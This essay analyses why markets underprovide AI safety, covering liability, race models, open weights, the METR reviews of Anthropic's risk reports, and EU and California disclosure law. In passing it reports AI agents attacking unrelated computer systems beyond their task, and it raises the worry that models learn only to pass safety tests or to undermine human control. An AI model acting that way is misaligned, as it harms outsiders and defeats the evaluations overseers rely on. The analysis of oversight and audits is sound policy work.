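A driver discovers a bad car within months, but protection against rare disasters is what Darby and Karni described as a credence attribute, a quality that buyers can't easily judge even after using the product. A chatbot that would help one user in a million make a weapon works well for everyone else. AI developers may not know how safe their models are either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests.

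Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee works because it costs a careless seller more. If a careful company's model causes a $10,000 loss for one customer in 10,000 each year, a promise to cover such losses costs the company $1 per customer a year. A careless company whose model causes that loss for one customer in 500 would pay $20. In 2023 Microsoft made a promise of this kind when it offered to defend business customers if copyright holders sued them over output from its Copilot assistant. Dulleck and his colleagues' market game, described in the first section, suggests that liability protects buyers better than the ability to verify what they received.

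Certification has a long record with physical products. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 with insurers' support, tests whether electrical goods cause fires. Its engineers can measure whether a wire overheats, but Cotra argues that nobody yet has an equivalent test for loss of control over AI. Reputation helps most when people notice failures and can trace them to a company, so it gives customers more protection from an assistant that deletes their files than from one that secretly helps a criminal.

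### A safety measure that no user would buy

Even customers with perfect information might refuse to pay for safety that mainly protects other people. Suppose an AI company has 10 million subscribers in a country of 300 million. A safety measure would cost $24 a year per subscriber and cut the yearly chance of the company's model causing a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. Each subscriber's payment would contribute equally to that reduction.

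| Per year | Cost | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| To the whole country | $240 million | $500 million |
| Of one subscriber's payment, to everyone | $24 | $50 |
| Of that payment, to the subscriber | $24 | Less than a millionth of a dollar |

The measure is worth twice its cost, yet no self-interested subscriber would buy it. Mildly altruistic subscribers wouldn't buy it either, because they would have to value a stranger's dollar at 48 cents or more (24/50). A law could require the measure, but each subscriber would pay $24 for only $1.67 of protection, so selfish subscribers might oppose it. The other 290 million people would get the same protection free.

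If the company were liable for the whole disaster, going without the measure would cost it an extra $500 million a year on average, which would give it a reason to act. But a company can't pay more than it has. If it had only $20 billion to lose, the measure would save it $100 million a year and cost $240 million. It would need to have at least $48 billion to lose for the savings to cover the cost.

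AI agents have already caused trouble for outsiders. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a large group of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

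Some safety work benefits the buyer. Businesses want agents that follow instructions, and training that stops an agent from damaging its owner's files may also stop it from attacking a stranger's. Competition should produce a fair amount of this work, but it gives companies much less reason to take precautions that benefit only strangers, such as refusing to help a paying customer with a cyberattack.

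### Developers racing each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of AI competition that does not include customers. In the model, teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

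If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is too careful, the follower can overtake it by taking more risk. The temptation depends on "enmity". At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, and at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The highest safety level the leader can afford is

**lead in skill ÷ enmity** (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%. Extra teams tend to narrow the lead. If skill varies evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, the average risk therefore rises from 67% to 83%.

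Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind also knows it can win only by taking more risk. Transparency could therefore intensify the race if companies publish how fast they are improving their models, though publishing how they test those models could still make AI safer.

The model assumes that one team wins everything, but several companies now sell comparable products and have to answer to their customers after an accident. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, considers such companies and argues that consumer demand, liability and regulation can all push them towards a responsible level of safety. This requires customers who can judge the product, courts that make companies pay for harm, and regulators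 who understand the technology. Where these pressures are weak, competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, even if they would all prefer that everyone be careful.

The invented figures below show how liability changes one company's decision. They give its yearly profit in billions of dollars.

| The company's choice | Its rival tests thoroughly | Its rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
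| Test thoroughly | 10 | 5 |
| Skip tests, no liability | 12 | 8 |
| Skip tests, expected liability of $2.5 billion | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Skip tests, expected liability of $4 billion | 8 | 4 |

Without liability, skipping tests is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both companies skip them and earn 8 instead of the 10 they would earn if both tested. With liability of $4 billion, testing is always more profitable. At $2.5 billion, a company should test only if it expects its rival to test too. Askell and her co-authors list trust among the conditions that make cooperation more likely. An auditor could provide that trust by confirming that the rival tests, and the audit's customers would then be other AI companies.

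### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei says Anthropic set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months. Customers probably had little to do with this. The British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and publishing a policy costs far less than delaying a product.

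The more expensive commitments have been harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to hold back models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Based on the table above, we would expect this from a company that thinks its rivals will skip tests.

Amodei himself doesn't rely on the market to make AI safer. He accepts that commercial incentives can also spur a "race to the bottom", and in September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, and asked governments to require this of its rivals too. The other parts of his plan need agreements between companies and between countries.

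Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees that companies racing for market share will produce terrible results, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026) praises the company for taking bold stands at substantial cost, but was not sure that a leaked bill it had drafted would be better than no law, because the bill would have overridden so much state law.

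The race model suggests another objection, that Anthropic narrowed everyone's lead by adding another strong team. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the others would have raced anyway, and that a careful company has more influence when it is among the leaders. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out. But the record supports a modest version of the race to the top, in which companies copy safety practices that are cheap or that governments also want.

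### Why developers publish their weights

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) investigated why AI companies publish their models' weights. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model on six aspects of openness, such as its licence and how much the company disclosed about training data, and counted how many developers built on it through the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

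The short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs, which include helping rivals. Only Qwen showed a clear short-term gain. Jamison and Yu conclude that owners expect to gain later. Outside developers adapt a model and find its faults, and the owner uses what they learn to improve the next one. A hundred additional developers were associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

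Openness also attracted fewer additional developers when the model was better. Its estimated effect on adoption is 6.453 − 14.923 × quality, which reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43. The median model scored 0.17 and the best scored 0.575. Owners of models near the top therefore have less to gain from openness, although outside inspection would be most useful for those models.

The result depends on assuming that owners choose the most profitable degree of openness. The study therefore attributes any openness that short-term income can't explain to expected future profit, even if the real reason was a founder's convictions or a government's wishes. It also leaves out competition from closed models. Still, if owners publish weights mainly as an investment, they may stop when they no longer expect it to be profitable.

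### Who could be an informed buyer

A large company can demand evidence that no individual could get. Cofone suggests that buyers ask what a system optimises for, how its errors affect different groups, and how the supplier tested it. If the supplier refuses to answer, the buyer should ask what harm disclosing that information would do. "It's proprietary" is a poor reason to withhold an error rate. Buyers can ask all of this without understanding the model's mathematics.

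But an informed buyer may not act for the people affected. The insurer UnitedHealth owned the company behind nH Predict, a tool used to set how long elderly patients received care. It could therefore see how the tool performed, but the patients were the ones harmed by its errors. According to an investigation by the news site STAT, which Cofone cites, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A US Senate investigation found that the denial rate more than doubled after the tool's introduction.

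Governments have more reason to consider harm to strangers and can write safety requirements into large contracts. They can also use their buying power to push for fewer safeguards, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic.

Insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, so they have an interest in measuring risk. They could charge careless AI companies more, or refuse to cover them. If the law required the invented company above to insure itself against the full $100 billion, the measure could save it up to $500 million a year in premiums. But insurers use past losses to set prices, and there is little record of losses from AI disasters. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

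### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can examine evidence that companies don't show their customers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other things, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July 2026.

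METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

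Customers who read only the company's conclusion would have learned that the risk was low, but not that this conclusion could stop being valid as the models improved.

In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

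Readers have to take much of this on trust as well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason if Armstrong and his co-authors are right about information and racing, but it also suits Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how often it applies. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

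Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law gives those supervisors their authority. METR's published criticism is some evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) also said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

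Evidence from another industry supports Gyges's concern about authority. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

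Volunteering for an audit also has the same disadvantage as volunteering information, because METR's reviews reveal weaknesses at Anthropic but nothing about a rival that allowed no outside review. There is no sign yet that customers punished Anthropic for this. Claude's website gained visits in October, though METR's review came out only on the 20th.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Disclosure laws reduce this disadvantage because they apply to competitors too. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. They must also prepare technical documents for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model. All but the most powerful open models are exempt from some of this paperwork.

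Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the safety evidence goes to officials, so customers benefit only if officials use it well.

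California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data.

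The ban on false statements is the part of California's law most directly relevant to the lemons problem, because it makes empty promises more expensive. But somebody has to discover the lie, and a company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $1 million fine. The law also lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. Companies must disclose whether outsiders examined a model, but they can comply by truthfully saying that nobody did.
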